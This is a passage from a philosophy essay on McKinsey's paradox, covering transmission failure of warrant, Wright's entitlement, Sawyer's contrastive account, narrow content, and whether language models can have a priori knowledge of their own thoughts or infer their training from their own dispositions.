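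The comparison with evolution works better here. A person may have a bold temperament and know it without recalling any daring acts. If the model's report draws directly on its tendency, it needs no information from outside the network beyond what gave the network the concepts and the tendency, and it could be a priori in the debate's sense. If the model relies on its earlier answers in the conversation, or on articles about how reckless language models are, its knowledge is empirical.

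A version of Kitcher's test could help tell these possibilities apart. The developers could retrain the model to be cautious, again without describing the behavior, and ask the same question. If its answer were still that it tends to take risks, it would probably be repeating a stored description. But even an a priori report would be about how the model behaves, whereas McKinsey's argument needs a premise about the content of its thoughts.

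A model might produce the sentence "I am thinking about water" by imitating the many people in its training text who say what they are thinking about. It might also infer from an earlier conversation about lakes what it is probably thinking about, as any reader could. In neither case would it have the a priori self-knowledge that McKinsey's argument requires.

No document in the training data could have recorded what the model is thinking now. If the thought itself produces the report, training had to supply the concepts of water and thinking and the ability to report thoughts, but not evidence that the report is true. Training may have shaped that ability much as evolution shaped human introspection, and evolution's role doesn't make people's knowledge of their own thoughts empirical. If externalism requires the training data to have some connection to water or to people who thought about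 it, that connection makes the thought possible but isn't evidence for the report.

The sentence may even pass the part of Kitcher's test that requires the belief to be true. Burge points out that anyone who thinks "I am thinking that water is wet" is thereby thinking that water is wet. But this guarantees the truth of a model's output only if the output expresses a thought.

A model applying McKinsey's argument to itself would do better to start from a present thought about water and conclude that it has the concept of water, since thinking about water requires that concept. Starting from "I have the concept of water" is less secure, because the model could have learned that claim from training text about language models.

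Of the four, then, only "I am thinking about water" could be the self-knowledge premise and also be a priori in the sense that McKinsey's argument requires. It could be both only if the thought produces the report. Šekrst accepts Lindsey's injection experiments as a limited and unreliable example of a report that depends on an internal state, but Lederman and Mahowald's results give reason to doubt that the models recognised what that state was about.

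## Transmission failure: why a valid argument may give no new reason

Suppose Oscar knows by reflection alone that he has the concept of water, and that nobody could have that concept unless their community had encountered water. He concludes that his community has encountered water (the external condition E). Around 2000, Martin Davies and Crispin Wright argued that this deduction could be valid and still give Oscar no new reason to believe E. If so, he has not learned anything about the world by reflecting, and the result may not be absurd after all.

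### Closure and transmission

Two principles about warrant are easy to confuse. Let P stand for an argument's premises taken together, and Q for its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) sets them out roughly like this:

*Closure:* if a person has warrant for P and knows that P entails Q, then she has warrant for Q.

*Transmission* is the principle that if a person has warrant for P and knows that P entails Q, then she has warrant for Q *because* of those two facts.

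Closure leaves open where her warrant for Q comes from. Transmission requires at least some of it to come from the argument.

The simplest case where closure holds but transmission fails is an openly circular argument. McKinsey (2003), in *Transmission of Warrant and Closure of Apriority*, uses the form "P and Q, so P". A woman sees rain through the window, opens it and feels the cold. She then reasons "It is raining and it is cold, so it is raining". Closure holds because she has warrant for both the premise and the conclusion. But she needed warrant for thinking it was raining before she could have any for thinking it was raining *and* cold, so the argument gives her no new warrant for thinking it is raining.

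Most useful arguments do give a new reason to believe their conclusions. In one of Wright's examples, a doctor learns that Jones ate a large risotto of poisonous toadstools three hours ago, infers that Jones has absorbed a lethal dose, and concludes that he will soon die. The doctor could see that the meal was evidence of a lethal dose without already having an opinion about whether Jones would die, so the argument supplies a first reason to expect his death. An argument can also add to existing reasons. A passenger on a train to Edinburgh sees the station sign at Newcastle, and five minutes later the ticket inspector tells her that she is not yet in Scotland. It follows that she is not yet in Edinburgh. She already knew that from the sign, but now she has a second reason to believe it.

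Other failures are less obvious than the one about rain. Jessica and Jocelyn are identical twins whom you can't tell apart. You see a girl who looks just like Jessica, conclude that she is Jessica, and deduce that she is not Jocelyn. Her appearance is a good reason to think she is Jessica only if you already have some reason to think she is not Jocelyn, for example because you know that Jocelyn is out of town. If you do, you have warrant for the conclusion, as closure requires, but that warrant comes from the reason you already had, and the deduction adds nothing to it.

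If the girl instead shows you a passport in Jessica's name, you can learn from the same deduction that she isn't Jocelyn. So whether warrant transmits depends on what supports the premises, as well as on the premises and conclusion themselves.

Wright (2012) observes in *Replies Part IV* that philosophers used to assume that recognisably valid reasoning from warranted premises always transmits warrant, and he thinks most would now disagree. But PhilPapers' *Transmission of Warrant* describes epistemologists as divided, with some insisting that every deduction transmits warrant and the rest disagreeing about which ones fail.

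### Wright's account

Wright's *Some Reflections on the Acquisition of Warrant by Inference* explains the twins by starting from the fact that evidence usually supports a claim only against a background of other information. A large brown bird of prey on a fence post may well be a golden eagle if you are in the Scottish Highlands, but in Welsh farmland it is probably a buzzard. Sometimes the background information you need includes something the claim entails. Your warrant for the claim then cannot transmit to that information, because you needed warrant for it first.

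Wright describes a traveller at an airport who hears an agent utter the words of a final boarding call. The traveller concludes that the agent has just announced final boarding in English. That conclusion entails that the agent understands some English. But if the traveller had no reason to think that the agent understood English, the sounds would not have been good evidence of an announcement.

People do not usually infer what they are thinking from evidence, so Wright needs a second account to cover knowledge that comes directly from perception or self-awareness. He builds it on an example of Fred Dretske's. A visitor to a zoo sees some zebras and knows what they are. If they are zebras, they are not mules cleverly painted to look like zebras. But she has not examined the animals closely enough to rule out a disguise, and it seems wrong to say she has learned by deduction that they are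 not painted mules. Dretske concluded that closure fails. Wright thinks that only transmission fails, because nobody could clear-headedly say "I can see that these are zebras, but for all I know they are painted mules".

Wright describes the structure of such cases using three claims. A is the premise, B is the conclusion, and C is the claim that one is in a misleading situation that would seem the same as the one in which A is true. Warrant for A does not transmit to B if four conditions hold.

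| Condition | At the zoo | In Oscar's case |
|---|---|---|
| A entails B | If they are zebras, they are not painted mules | If he has the concept of water, his community has encountered water |
| The situation would seem the same if C were true | Animals that only look like zebras would look no different | On Dry Earth, he would still seem to have the concept |
| C would stop the person's way of knowing from working properly | Looking is no way to identify animals whose appearance is deceptive | There would be no concept of water for self-awareness to detect |
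| If B were false, C would be true | Painted mules would be animals that only look like zebras | Without encounters with water, the word "water" would express no concept |

The third condition originally required only that C be incompatible with A. Brian McLaughlin objected that this was too easy to satisfy. In Jessica Brown's example, you glimpse a fox in the rubbish and conclude that it is not a cat. Your glimpse could have been misleading, and if the animal were a cat it would not be a fox, so the original conditions wrongly imply that you cannot learn by deduction that it is not a cat. Wright's revised condition avoids this result, since a cat in the rubbish would not stop your eyes from working.

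Oscar's warrant for the dependence premise comes from philosophical reflection on Twin Earth and Dry Earth, and it does not depend on whether his own community has ever encountered water. His warrant for the self-knowledge premise is that, on reflection, it seems to him that he has the concept of water. It would seem that way on Dry Earth too, so to take the impression at face value, he has to set aside the possibility that he is on Dry Earth. According to the table, he would be there if E were false, so he also has to set aside the possibility that E is false. His conclusion therefore only states something he had already taken for granted.

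This explanation depends on a strong form of externalism, on which a natural-kind word that refers to nothing expresses no concept. If Korman is right that Dry Oscar has a different concept that applies to anything watery, Oscar cannot know the dependence premise by reflection. In that case, we don't need transmission failure to explain why he cannot deduce E.

### Twin Earth and the missing liquid

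The table's bottom-right entry is doubtful for another reason, as Wright admits. Suppose Oscar's community had never encountered water because its lakes contained XYZ. Then E would be false, but Oscar would not be under any illusion of having a concept, because his word "water" would express the concept of twin water. Whether the fourth condition holds depends on whether Oscar would have been on Dry Earth or Twin Earth if E had been false, and it is hard to see how to settle that.

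Wright solves this by adding a line to the argument, which says that if Oscar's community has encountered water, then it has encountered water *or some other watery stuff*. If this new conclusion were false, Oscar would be on Dry Earth and his word "water" would express nothing, so all four conditions hold. Wright therefore concludes that warrant does not transmit to the claim that there is or has been watery stuff around Oscar.

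This requires a surprising concession, that McKinsey's original argument *does* transmit warrant. Once Oscar may assume that his community has encountered some watery stuff, the argument gives him warrant for the further claim that this stuff is water. Wright considers that harmless because "water" is Oscar's word for whatever watery stuff he is acquainted with. People can know in the same way that they are "here", wherever they are. This seems right, since Oscar cannot learn from the argument that the stuff is H2O, and Twin Oscar could reason just as successfully that the stuff on his planet is what he calls "water". The argument still gives Oscar no new reason to believe the surprising part of E, that there is any such liquid at all.

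### Davies's limits

In 1998 Davies proposed two general principles, which Beebee quotes and criticises in *Transfer of Warrant, Begging the Question and Semantic Externalism* (2000). The first is that warrant cannot pass from A to B if B has to be true for our warrant for A to count as warrant. This principle applies to G. E. Moore's proof of an external world: "Here is a hand; if there is a hand here, there is an external world; so there is an external world." Moore's experience of a hand is a reason to believe the first premise only if there is an external world.

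The second principle is that warrant cannot pass from A to B if B must be true for the person to be able to believe A. If the dependence premise is true and E is false, Oscar lacks the concept of water. He then cannot believe "I have the concept of water" or the dependence premise, because both contain that concept. So, by this principle, his warrant for the premises cannot pass to E.

But the second principle blocks good arguments too. One example is "I believe that water is wet, so somebody is capable of believing something". Nobody could believe the premise unless the conclusion were true, yet the inference seems fine. Wright (2000) reports in *Replies* that this example persuaded him and Davies that the principle needed revising.

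Davies's later version blocks transmission if a person could not rationally doubt the conclusion while accepting that one premise is available for her to think and that she has warrant for the others. Wright objects that this is still too strict, because it ignores the kind of warrant she has for the dependence premise. For example, an opponent of externalism might have a brain injury and forget every encounter that anyone in his community ever had with water. He then questions members of many other societies who have the concept of water and finds that all of them have encountered it. He infers that everyone with the concept has probably encountered water. Since he has the concept himself, he concludes that his own community has too.

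This man uses the same three-line argument as Oscar, but he learns something from it. If he discovered that his community had never encountered water, he would give up his generalisation about people who have the concept, and would have no reason to doubt that he had it himself. Oscar would instead have to give up the claim that he has the concept, because he accepts the dependence premise as a necessary truth. The argument therefore fails to transmit warrant only for someone who accepts the dependence premise for the externalist's reasons.

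### Beebee's objection

Beebee thinks Davies conflates two ways an argument can fail to convince. An argument *begs the question* against someone if her reasons for doubting the conclusion are also reasons to reject the evidence for a premise. It *fails to transmit warrant* if someone who has warrant for the premises cannot use them to support the conclusion. Beebee gives the example of a person who reads in *The Australian* that the Crows won the Grand Final and concludes that they did. The argument would not move a sceptic who doubted the existence of newspapers and football teams, but it is an excellent way for anyone else to find out who won. So Moore's proof and Oscar's argument may still transmit warrant to the rest of us, even though neither would move a sceptic.

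According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now widely accept this distinction between transmitting warrant and being able to resolve doubt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology* notes that some of Moore's sympathisers think his proof can justify its conclusion even though it cannot resolve doubt about it.

Beebee also gives two explanations of why Moore's proof can seem useless, neither of which appeals to a special limit on transmission. The first is that we may already have as much warrant for believing in the external world as anybody could have. Similarly, a logician who is certain of a theorem gains nothing from another proof of it, although the same proof could convince a first-year student. Beebee calls this a ceiling effect and is unsure whether it applies to the water case. The second is that people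 reasoning privately may only be bringing out consequences of what they already know. Whether or not we call this transmission, Oscar's argument would be no worse than other arguments people run through in their heads. Beebee is therefore willing to say that Oscar can justify E this way as long as nobody has raised the possibility of Dry Earth, and challenges anyone who disagrees to explain what is wrong with his reasoning without mentioning sceptics.

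### The same point with numbers

Probability offers an explanation of that kind. Let S be the fact that, when Oscar reflects, it seems to him that he has the concept of water. How strongly S supports E depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable S would be if E were true with how probable it would be if E were false:

likelihood ratio = P(S | E) / P(S | not-E)

Multiplying the odds on E by this ratio gives the new odds once Oscar takes S into account. Suppose E starts with a probability of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1, and that if E were false, Oscar would be somewhere like Dry Earth, where everything would seem the same to him. Then S is equally probable whether or not E is true, so the ratio is 1. The odds stay at 9 to 1, so the probability of E stays at 0.9.

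Having the concept of water entails E, so the probability that Oscar has the concept cannot exceed the probability of E, which is 0.9. His impression of having the concept, however vivid, cannot raise the probability of the self-knowledge premise above 0.9, so it cannot raise the probability of the conclusion above 0.9 either.

Suppose that, before he reflects, Oscar could be any of 1,000 people for all he knows. E is true for 900 of them and false for the other 100. Half of each group seem to themselves to have the concept, and the 450 of these for whom E is true are right. When Oscar finds that he seems to have the concept, he can rule out the 500 people who don't seem to themselves to have it.

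| Claim | Probability before Oscar reflects | Probability after he seems to have the concept |
|---|---|---|
| He has the concept of water | 0.45 (450 of 1,000) | 0.90 (450 of 500) |
| E is true | 0.90 (900 of 1,000) | 0.90 (450 of 500) |
| He is not under an illusion of having the concept | 0.95 (950 of 1,000) | 0.90 (450 of 500) |

The same evidence doubles the probability of the premise, leaves the probability of E unchanged, and slightly lowers the probability that he is free of illusion, even though the premise entails both of the other claims. The last probability falls because anyone who has this illusion seems to have the concept. Roger White used similar reasoning in 2006 about a person who seems to see her hand. She would expect the same experience if she were a handless brain in a vat being fed images of a hand, so the experience cannot be evidence that she isn't one.

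The calculation also shows why a passport can help you tell the twins apart when their appearance can't. Suppose you think the girl is equally likely to be Jessica or Jocelyn. Her face has a likelihood ratio of 1, so seeing it leaves your probability that she is Jessica at 0.5. If a passport in Jessica's name is 99 times as probable when the girl is Jessica as when she is Jocelyn, seeing it raises that probability to 0.99.

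The weak point is the assumption that Oscar would be somewhere like Dry Earth if E were false. He could instead be on a dry planet without any illusion, where nobody had ever heard of water. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people for whom E is false live on planets like that and none of them seems to have the concept, while half of the other 50 seem to have it. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises the odds to 18 to 1 and the probability of E to about 0.95. Oscar's reflection would therefore give him some evidence for E.

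This does not rescue the original deduction. Oscar has apparently been drinking and washing in water all his life, so he ruled out those planets by observation long before he started to reflect. Even if he hadn't, he would now be reasoning from an effect to its probable cause. To do that, he would need to know roughly how often people on dry planets seem to have the concept, which he can't learn from a thought experiment.

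### Where the argument starts

Someone could object that S is the wrong evidence. Perhaps Oscar's evidence is that he has the concept of water, not just that he seems to have it. The probability of E given that he has the concept is 1, so if he can use that fact as evidence, the argument transmits warrant. Some philosophers hold a similar view of perception, on which a person who sees her hand has the hand itself as her evidence, not merely an experience that a hallucination could match.

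In a later paper, *Closure and Transmission Again*, Wright accepts that the starting point makes this difference, but argues that the problem then moves to an earlier step. He also proposes a simpler test: an argument can extend your knowledge only if you could be open-minded about its conclusion and still regard your grounds for the premises as good. In his example of an argument that fails this test, he looks up at a town clock showing 10.51 and reasons that it must be 10.51, so the clock must be right. Anyone who was open-minded about whether the clock was right would have to be open-minded about whether it was 10.51.

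The test is hard to apply to Oscar. Being open-minded about E need not weaken his philosophical grounds for the dependence premise, and we know too little about how people know their own thoughts to say what would weaken his grounds for the self-knowledge premise. It is also odd for him to be open-minded about E, because he has to use the concept of water to wonder whether his community has encountered water, and by the dependence premise he could not have that concept if E were false. In *Replies*, Wright had called this a foolish form of scepticism. A smarter sceptic asks whether Oscar's apparent thoughts about "water" have any content, which Oscar can wonder about without using the concept.

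In the later paper, Wright builds this smarter doubt into the argument. Suppose a butterfly collector hallucinates a specimen and thinks "That is a new species". There is no butterfly for "that" to refer to, so by externalist standards he has not had a complete thought. But something is going on in his head, since it explains why he swings his net. Likewise, Dry Oscar has something that plays the role of a concept of water in his reasoning and behaviour (a *water-role*), whether or not it is a real concept. Oscar has one too, and both can know by reflection that they do. To move from "I have a water-role" to "I have the concept of water", Oscar needs his community to have encountered something that makes the water-role a real concept. Wright holds that only water could do this, so the condition is equivalent to E.

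On this version, McKinsey's three lines transmit warrant, and the failure is in how Oscar reaches the first. This avoids the problem that Oscar uses the concept of water in doubting E, but it concedes a lot. Wright now says that, strictly speaking, Oscar knows by pure self-knowledge only that he has the water-role, which he shares with Dry Oscar. That is close to McKinsey's view that people have armchair knowledge only of the internal features of their thoughts.

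James Pryor, who published the chapter *What's Wrong with McKinsey-Style Reasoning?* in 2007, had located the problem in the premises instead. Larkin's *Comments on Pryor's "Externalism about Content and McKinsey-Style Reasoning"* (2002) outlines the diagnosis from an earlier paper of Pryor's. Oscar cannot know by reflection whether the people who introduced the word "water" succeeded in picking out a natural kind. If the word would have expressed a substitute concept had they failed, he cannot know the dependence premise by reflection. If it would have expressed nothing, he cannot know the self-knowledge premise by reflection, because he would first have to know that he was thinking a thought with some content.

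Larkin disputes the last step, arguing that a small child can know that she is thinking that water puts out fires without having any notion of a thought's content. She does not need to establish first that her thought has content. Larkin is right about the child, but this does not show that her warrant is independent of whether her thought has content. A traveller who hears a boarding call may never have considered whether the agent understands English, but she has warrant for thinking that there was an announcement only if she also has warrant for thinking that the agent understands English.

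### McKinsey's reply

The argument from "I have toothache" to the existence of teeth suggests that a premise is not a priori if its warrant depends on warrant for the conclusion and people can get warrant for the conclusion only by investigation. Boghossian doubted that anyone could know an argument's premises without investigation but be unable to learn its conclusion without it. He took the example to show only that "I have toothache" is not a priori.

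Wright's account explains why Boghossian is right about toothache. A pain that feels like toothache is a reason to think that I have toothache only if I have warrant for thinking that I have teeth, and I got that warrant by looking in mirrors and chewing. So the argument fails to transmit warrant, but one of its premises is still empirical. If Oscar's case is like this one, the self-knowledge premise is empirical, which is one of the outcomes McKinsey's argument was supposed to force on externalists.

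In his 2003 paper, McKinsey makes this his main reply to Davies and Wright. He accepts that transmission often fails in the relevant cases but insists that his argument never assumed otherwise. His example is Laura, who raises her eyebrows and whistles as George strolls by. On McKinsey's view of names, "Laura is thinking that George is cute" entails that George exists. Nobody could get a first reason to believe that George exists by deducing it from that sentence, because having warrant for the sentence requires already having warrant for believing that he exists. But if Laura could know a priori that she was thinking that George was cute, she could also know a priori that he existed. She can't, so her knowledge of what she is thinking is not a priori either.

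The argument therefore needs only the principle that McKinsey relied on in 2002, here called *closure of apriority*. It requires that Q be knowable a priori if P is, but not that anyone come to know Q by deducing it from P. McKinsey concedes that transmission failure makes this principle harder to prove in general, because we can no longer assume that a thinker could always come to know Q that way. But he proves a restricted version that covers two kinds of case. In one, warrant transmits, and the thinker can know Q by deducing it from P. In the other, her warrant for P depends on her having warrant for Q. If her warrant for Q came from investigation, her warrant for P would rest partly on investigation too, and she would not know P a priori.

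Davies had suggested that the argument works only for a strict kind of a priori knowledge, which makes no empirical assumptions, and not for a weaker kind, which merely does not rest on investigation. McKinsey answers that the restricted principle holds for both. For the strict kind, McKinsey argues that if later evidence could undermine the warrant for Q, it could also undermine any warrant for P that depended on that warrant.

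This is awkward for Wright, because the better the case that Oscar's self-knowledge presupposes warrant for E, the more clearly McKinsey's restricted principle applies. The probabilities support the same conclusion. Oscar can be no more confident that he has the concept of water than he is of E. If his confidence in E comes from a lifetime of drinking and swimming, then his confidence that he has the concept comes partly from that experience too.

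In *Some Reflections*, Wright agrees that closure holds for a priori warrant in both of McKinsey's senses. For Wright, the paradox would be Oscar *earning* a warrant for E by reflection, that is, finding out that E is true. Transmission failure rules that out, so it defeats the version of McKinsey's argument in which externalism makes reflection a way of discovering facts about the environment. McKinsey's original presentation encouraged that reading by describing Oscar as deducing E from what he knows. But transmission failure doesn't defeat the version in which the absurd result is simply that Oscar can know E without investigation, however he comes to know it. Boghossian's three lines also lead to that result.

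Wright has since come to doubt closure too. *Closure and Transmission Again* ends by arguing that a person can know one claim, and know that it entails a second, even though nobody could know the second. The clearest examples of such unknowable claims are very general assumptions that we have to take for granted in any investigation, such as that there is an external world. This does not obviously help Oscar. His community's dealings with water are an ordinary historical fact, which he could check by turning on a tap. To keep his self-knowledge a priori while accepting the dependence premise, he needs a warrant for E that does not come from observation or testimony, such as a default entitlement to assume that his concepts are in order.

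## The remaining replies: accept the conclusion or give up a premise

Wright's defence of armchair self-knowledge therefore depends on whether Oscar can have a warrant for E that did not come from experience.

### A warrant that nobody earned

Wright (2004), in *Warrant for Nothing*, uses an old sceptical argument about dreaming to argue that there could be such a warrant. A test of whether I am awake is worthless unless I already have warrant for thinking that I am not dreaming the test. The sceptic concludes that I have no warrant for believing I am awake. Wright points out that the argument shows only that I cannot get *evidence* that I am awake, so the sceptic's conclusion follows only if all warrant consists of evidence.

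Wright calls the other kind of warrant entitlement, and thinks people have it for assumptions they must make to investigate anything. A woman can have her eyesight tested, but she has to trust her hearing when the optician tells her the result. Similarly, nobody could check all their concepts at once, because they would need some concepts to check the others. So Oscar may assume without evidence that his concepts are in order, unless he has a reason to doubt it. If he also knows the dependence premise, this assumption commits him to E, and Wright holds that he is entitled to E as well. Any evidence for E would have to be empirical, but he doesn't need any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this default warrant to the presumption of innocence.

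Jessica Brown, Sarah Sawyer and Anthony Brueckner have objected that this concedes what McKinsey found absurd, that Oscar could have any armchair warrant for E. Sawyer (2015) points out in *Contrastive Self-Knowledge and the McKinsey Paradox* that the transmission reply was supposed to preserve the claim that nobody can know such facts a priori, but ends up rejecting it. Pritchard (2002) also argues, in *McKinsey paradoxes, radical scepticism, and the transmission of knowledge across known entailments*, that the reply fails to meet McKinsey's challenge, although it might help with a related paradox about scepticism.

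Defenders answer that the warrant is "thin". For Wright, this means that Oscar did nothing to earn it and loses it as soon as a serious doubt arises. Davies considers another sense, in which a thin warrant for "I am thinking that water is wet" might not be a warrant for "I am thinking that H2O is wet".

Oscar's warrant for E is less surprising if it is thin in Wright's sense, but its thinness also weakens his self-knowledge. If he had a real reason to suspect that everyone had hallucinated the lakes, he would lose his entitlement to E and would have to investigate before he could know what he was thinking. This restriction is mild, because such reasons hardly ever arise.

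A more serious worry is that entitlements seem so easy to get. Suppose Oscar hears a sailor mention "brell", a metal from a distant island, and starts using the word for whatever metal that is. Years later, he remembers the word but not where he heard it. If strong externalism applies to "brell", he is entitled to assume that his concept is in order, and therefore that somebody has come across brell. But a word whose source he has forgotten seems a poor basis for believing that a metal exists. Wright could reply that the word's unknown origin is a reason for doubt. Oscar's entitlement would then depend on what experience has taught him about where words come from, so it starts to look empirical.

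*On Epistemic Alchemy* raises the related problem that Wright's proposal seems to make it easy to convert a mere entitlement to accept a claim into a justification for believing it. Oscar's entitlement to E allows reflection to justify his belief that he has the concept of water, and that belief entails E. If he is justified in believing whatever obviously follows from his justified beliefs, he is justified in believing E.

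Sawyer also questions whether Oscar needs a prior warrant for E. A visitor to the zoo can know by looking that the animals are zebras only if they are not painted mules. It doesn't follow that she needs *warrant* for believing that they are not, and many philosophers deny that she does. If Oscar's self-knowledge works the same way, E has to be true, but he needs no prior warrant for it. He then needs no entitlement, but there is also no longer an obvious reason why the deduction couldn't give him a first warrant for E.

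### Accepting some armchair knowledge of the world

Sawyer accepted this consequence in a 1998 paper, *Privileged Access to the World*. She thinks Oscar's deduction can give him a non-empirical warrant for E, but one too weak to refute a sceptic about the external world. Many readers took her to be offering a refutation of scepticism, an interpretation she rejects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

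Thorpe (2022), in *Merely superficially contingent a priori knowledge and the McKinsey paradox*, also argues that the conclusion is acceptable. The title uses a phrase from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who imagined giving the name "Julius" to whoever invented the zip. "If one person invented the zip, Julius did" could have been false, since someone else might have invented it. But anyone who understands how the name works can know that the sentence is true without learning anything about zips.

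Strong externalism makes E look somewhat similar. On Dry Earth, the sentence "my community has encountered water" would express nothing, so nobody there could use it to say something false. Oscar can therefore accept the sentence safely, provided it expresses something when he uses it. But whether it does depends on whether there has ever been watery stuff around him, which is the surprising part of E.

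In her 2015 paper, Sawyer tries to avoid armchair knowledge of E with a different theory of knowledge, on which knowing that something is the case always means knowing that it is the case *rather than* certain alternatives. The visitor to the zoo knows that the animals are zebras rather than elephants or giraffes, but not that they are zebras rather than painted mules. Likewise, Oscar knows by reflection that he is thinking about water rather than coffee or crackers. To deduce E, he would have to know that he is thinking about water rather than "dwater", Sawyer's name for whatever concept he would have on Dry Earth. He cannot tell the difference by reflection, so he does not know the premise the deduction requires.

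He *can* know by reflection that he is thinking about water rather than twin water because, as Wright also holds, "water" is his word for whatever watery stuff is around him. He can therefore also know by reflection that he is related to water rather than to twin water. Sawyer acknowledges that the contrastive account has more in common with her earlier view than it might seem.

The account explains why the deduction looks valid, since people usually leave the alternatives unstated. But Oscar still cannot know by reflection that his concept of water refers to anything. Korman and Haukioja accept the same limit without a new theory of knowledge.

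Putnam had offered a separate armchair argument about the world in 1981. Suppose that you have always been a brain in a vat of nutrients, that a computer produces all your experiences, and that nothing else exists. Thorpe and Wright, in *Putnam's Proof Revisited*, set out Putnam's argument against this possibility roughly as follows:

1. If you had always been a brain in a vat, you could not refer to brains in vats.
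2. You can refer to brains in vats.
3. So you have not always been a brain in a vat.

The first premise comes from externalism, because a brain that had always been in a vat would never have had suitable contact with brains or vats. The second seems obvious, since you have just understood the story.

Someone could object that the second premise presupposes the conclusion, as Wright says of McKinsey's argument. Thorpe and Wright think the two cases may differ. Taking the possibility of Dry Earth seriously means doubting whether "water" expresses any concept. But a brain in a vat might have concepts of other things, such as parts of the computer program. If so, you can take seriously the possibility that you are a brain in a vat without doubting that your words are meaningful, and you can still say that your phrase "brains in vats" refers to brains in vats. On the charge of begging the question,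 Thorpe and Wright give the Scottish verdict of "not proven", because they have not identified any positive evidence for the second premise.

Even if Putnam's argument succeeds, it doesn't show that nobody put your brain in a vat last night, since you would have learned your words before then. Thorpe and Wright reply that you could rule this out because you know the technology did not exist last week. But they also describe a case in which scientists put your brain in a vat a few years ago and have since given you all your beliefs about what technology can do. They take no stand on whether anyone can answer this case.

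Putnam's argument gives some independent support to the idea that reflection can reveal something about a thinker's surroundings. But it rules out only one strange history, which is much less than showing that water exists.

### Giving up armchair self-knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, most philosophers think that people have a special way of knowing their own minds. McKinsey limits this special knowledge to the features that make a thought the thought it is. This has a surprising consequence for Dave, the student who took the department chairman, Larry, for a janitor. If being about Larry is not one of those features, Dave could have had the same thought while another man was sweeping the room, although it would have been about that man. McKinsey therefore has to reject the plausible principle that a thought's content makes it the thought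 it is. He argues that externalists who keep the principle must give up armchair self-knowledge entirely.

Pierre Jacob, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, would be willing to give up the premise about introspective self-knowledge. He wrote in 2004 that philosophers had rejected nearly everything once thought to make introspection special. He considered externalism more plausible than any claim about introspective self-knowledge, and thought it was backwards to use such claims to refute externalism.

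Psychological research that casts doubt on introspection gives this view some support. But much of the best-known research is about how people explain their own actions. McKinsey's argument requires only that Oscar can tell by reflection that he is thinking that water is wet, and he could do that even if he were often wrong about his motives.

Bill Brewer's objection applies only to concepts of kinds. He suggests that having a non-empty concept of a kind requires being able to pick out instances of it by perception. Anyone with the concept of water would then know of some water before they could know that they were thinking about water. On this view, Oscar cannot learn E from his self-knowledge because that self-knowledge already depends on knowing E.

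Brewer's requirement seems too strong. Putnam could not pick out an elm by looking, yet externalists usually say he could think about elms because other people could identify them. A text-only language model could not meet the requirement at all.

Peter Carruthers argued in 2011 that people attribute thoughts to themselves by interpreting sensory input, much as they interpret other people. They have more evidence about themselves, including sensations from inside the body. In Byrne's terms, Oscar could keep privileged access to his thoughts while losing much of his peculiar access.

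It is less clear that this makes his self-knowledge empirical in the sense McKinsey needs, since feeling one's own body does not involve investigating the external world. Carruthers's account would block the deduction if Oscar also had to use what he knows about his surroundings to interpret himself. People use such knowledge when they interpret strangers. A visitor to Twin Earth who knew some chemistry would take the word "water" there to mean XYZ. But Oscar does not seem to use any chemistry when he interprets himself.

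Mark Rowlands accepts that Oscar cannot know a priori that he is thinking that water is wet, but argues that Oscar can know a priori that *if E holds*, he is thinking that water is wet. E alone does not guarantee that he is having this thought, since his community could have encountered water while he was thinking about something else. He must therefore know the internal part of the thought by reflection, with only the external part left uncertain.

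But the conditional itself contains the concept of water. If the dependence premise is true, nobody could think the conditional unless E held. So if Oscar can know by reflection that he is thinking it, he can deduce E after all. He would be safer with a conditional about his words, such as "If my surroundings are suitable, my sentence 'water is wet' expresses a thought."

### Narrow content

Oscar might know many conditionals of this kind, each about what he would be thinking in a different environment. Together they would come close to describing narrow content, if narrow content is understood as a function from environments to ordinary contents.

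Take the Briton and the American who know nothing about salad and both say "chicory is delicious". Their thoughts are about different leaves, but each thought follows the same rule:

- If the people around the thinker use "chicory" as the British do, the thought is about the leaf that Americans call endive.
- If they use it as Americans do, the thought is about the leaf that the British call endive.

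Neither speaker could state this rule, but both are disposed to follow other people's usage, and they could recognise by reflection that they are thinking of whatever leaf people around them call "chicory". They cannot deduce which leaf that is, and they cannot even deduce that there is one, because the rule can also specify what they would be thinking if there were none.

Someone who accepts narrow content can keep externalism for ordinary content or reject it altogether. Sawyer cites Segal as a philosopher who rejects it, and notes that the conflict with armchair self-knowledge is only part of Segal's case against it.

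Either way, narrow content is an odd thing to know. "Chicory is delicious" is true or false only given which leaf it is about, so the Briton knows less from the armchair than he would tell a friend he was thinking. Rejecting externalism may not secure armchair self-knowledge either, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers think internalism also conflicts with it.

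### What each reply costs

| Reply | Can Oscar know from the armchair that he is thinking that water is wet? | Does he have an armchair warrant for E? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright's entitlement | Yes, unless a serious doubt arises | Yes, an unearned one | He has warrant for a historical fact without any evidence |
| Sawyer's earlier view | Yes | Yes, a weak one from the deduction | Reflection can tell him about liquids |
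| Sawyer's contrastive account | Yes, as opposed to thinking about coffee | Only as opposed to being related to twin water | All knowledge needs a set of alternatives |
| Giving up armchair self-knowledge | No | No | He needs experience to know even ordinary thoughts |
| Rowlands's conditional | Only if E holds | No, unless he can know that he is thinking the conditional | The conditional contains the concept in question |
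| Narrow content | Only the narrow part | No | What he knows is not yet true or false |

Nobody has to accept any of these drawbacks if the dependence premise is false or empirical, as it seems to be in its simplest form. For someone who accepts the premise as a priori, Wright's reply differs little in practice from giving up armchair self-knowledge. On either view, an adult Oscar can usually say what he is thinking without getting out of his chair, because he has either a default entitlement to E or plenty of past experience of water. The difference matters more when he has a word but no experience to support it, as with "brell". Then it seems better to say that he does not yet know whether he has a concept of a metal than that he is entitled to believe the metal exists.

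## Inferring training from one's own dispositions

A model could also draw conclusions about its training without relying on externalism, by asking what kind of training probably produced its behaviour. Doctors reason in the same way from symptoms to diseases. The model would need to know how training shapes behaviour, which it cannot learn from thought experiments.

### Why the inference is not modus ponens

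*The Reasoning Trap* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example. Systems trained with RLHF produce strongly "preference-aligned" outputs, roughly the kind people like. A model observes that its own outputs are consistently like this and concludes that its developers probably used RLHF. The paper labels this step modus ponens.

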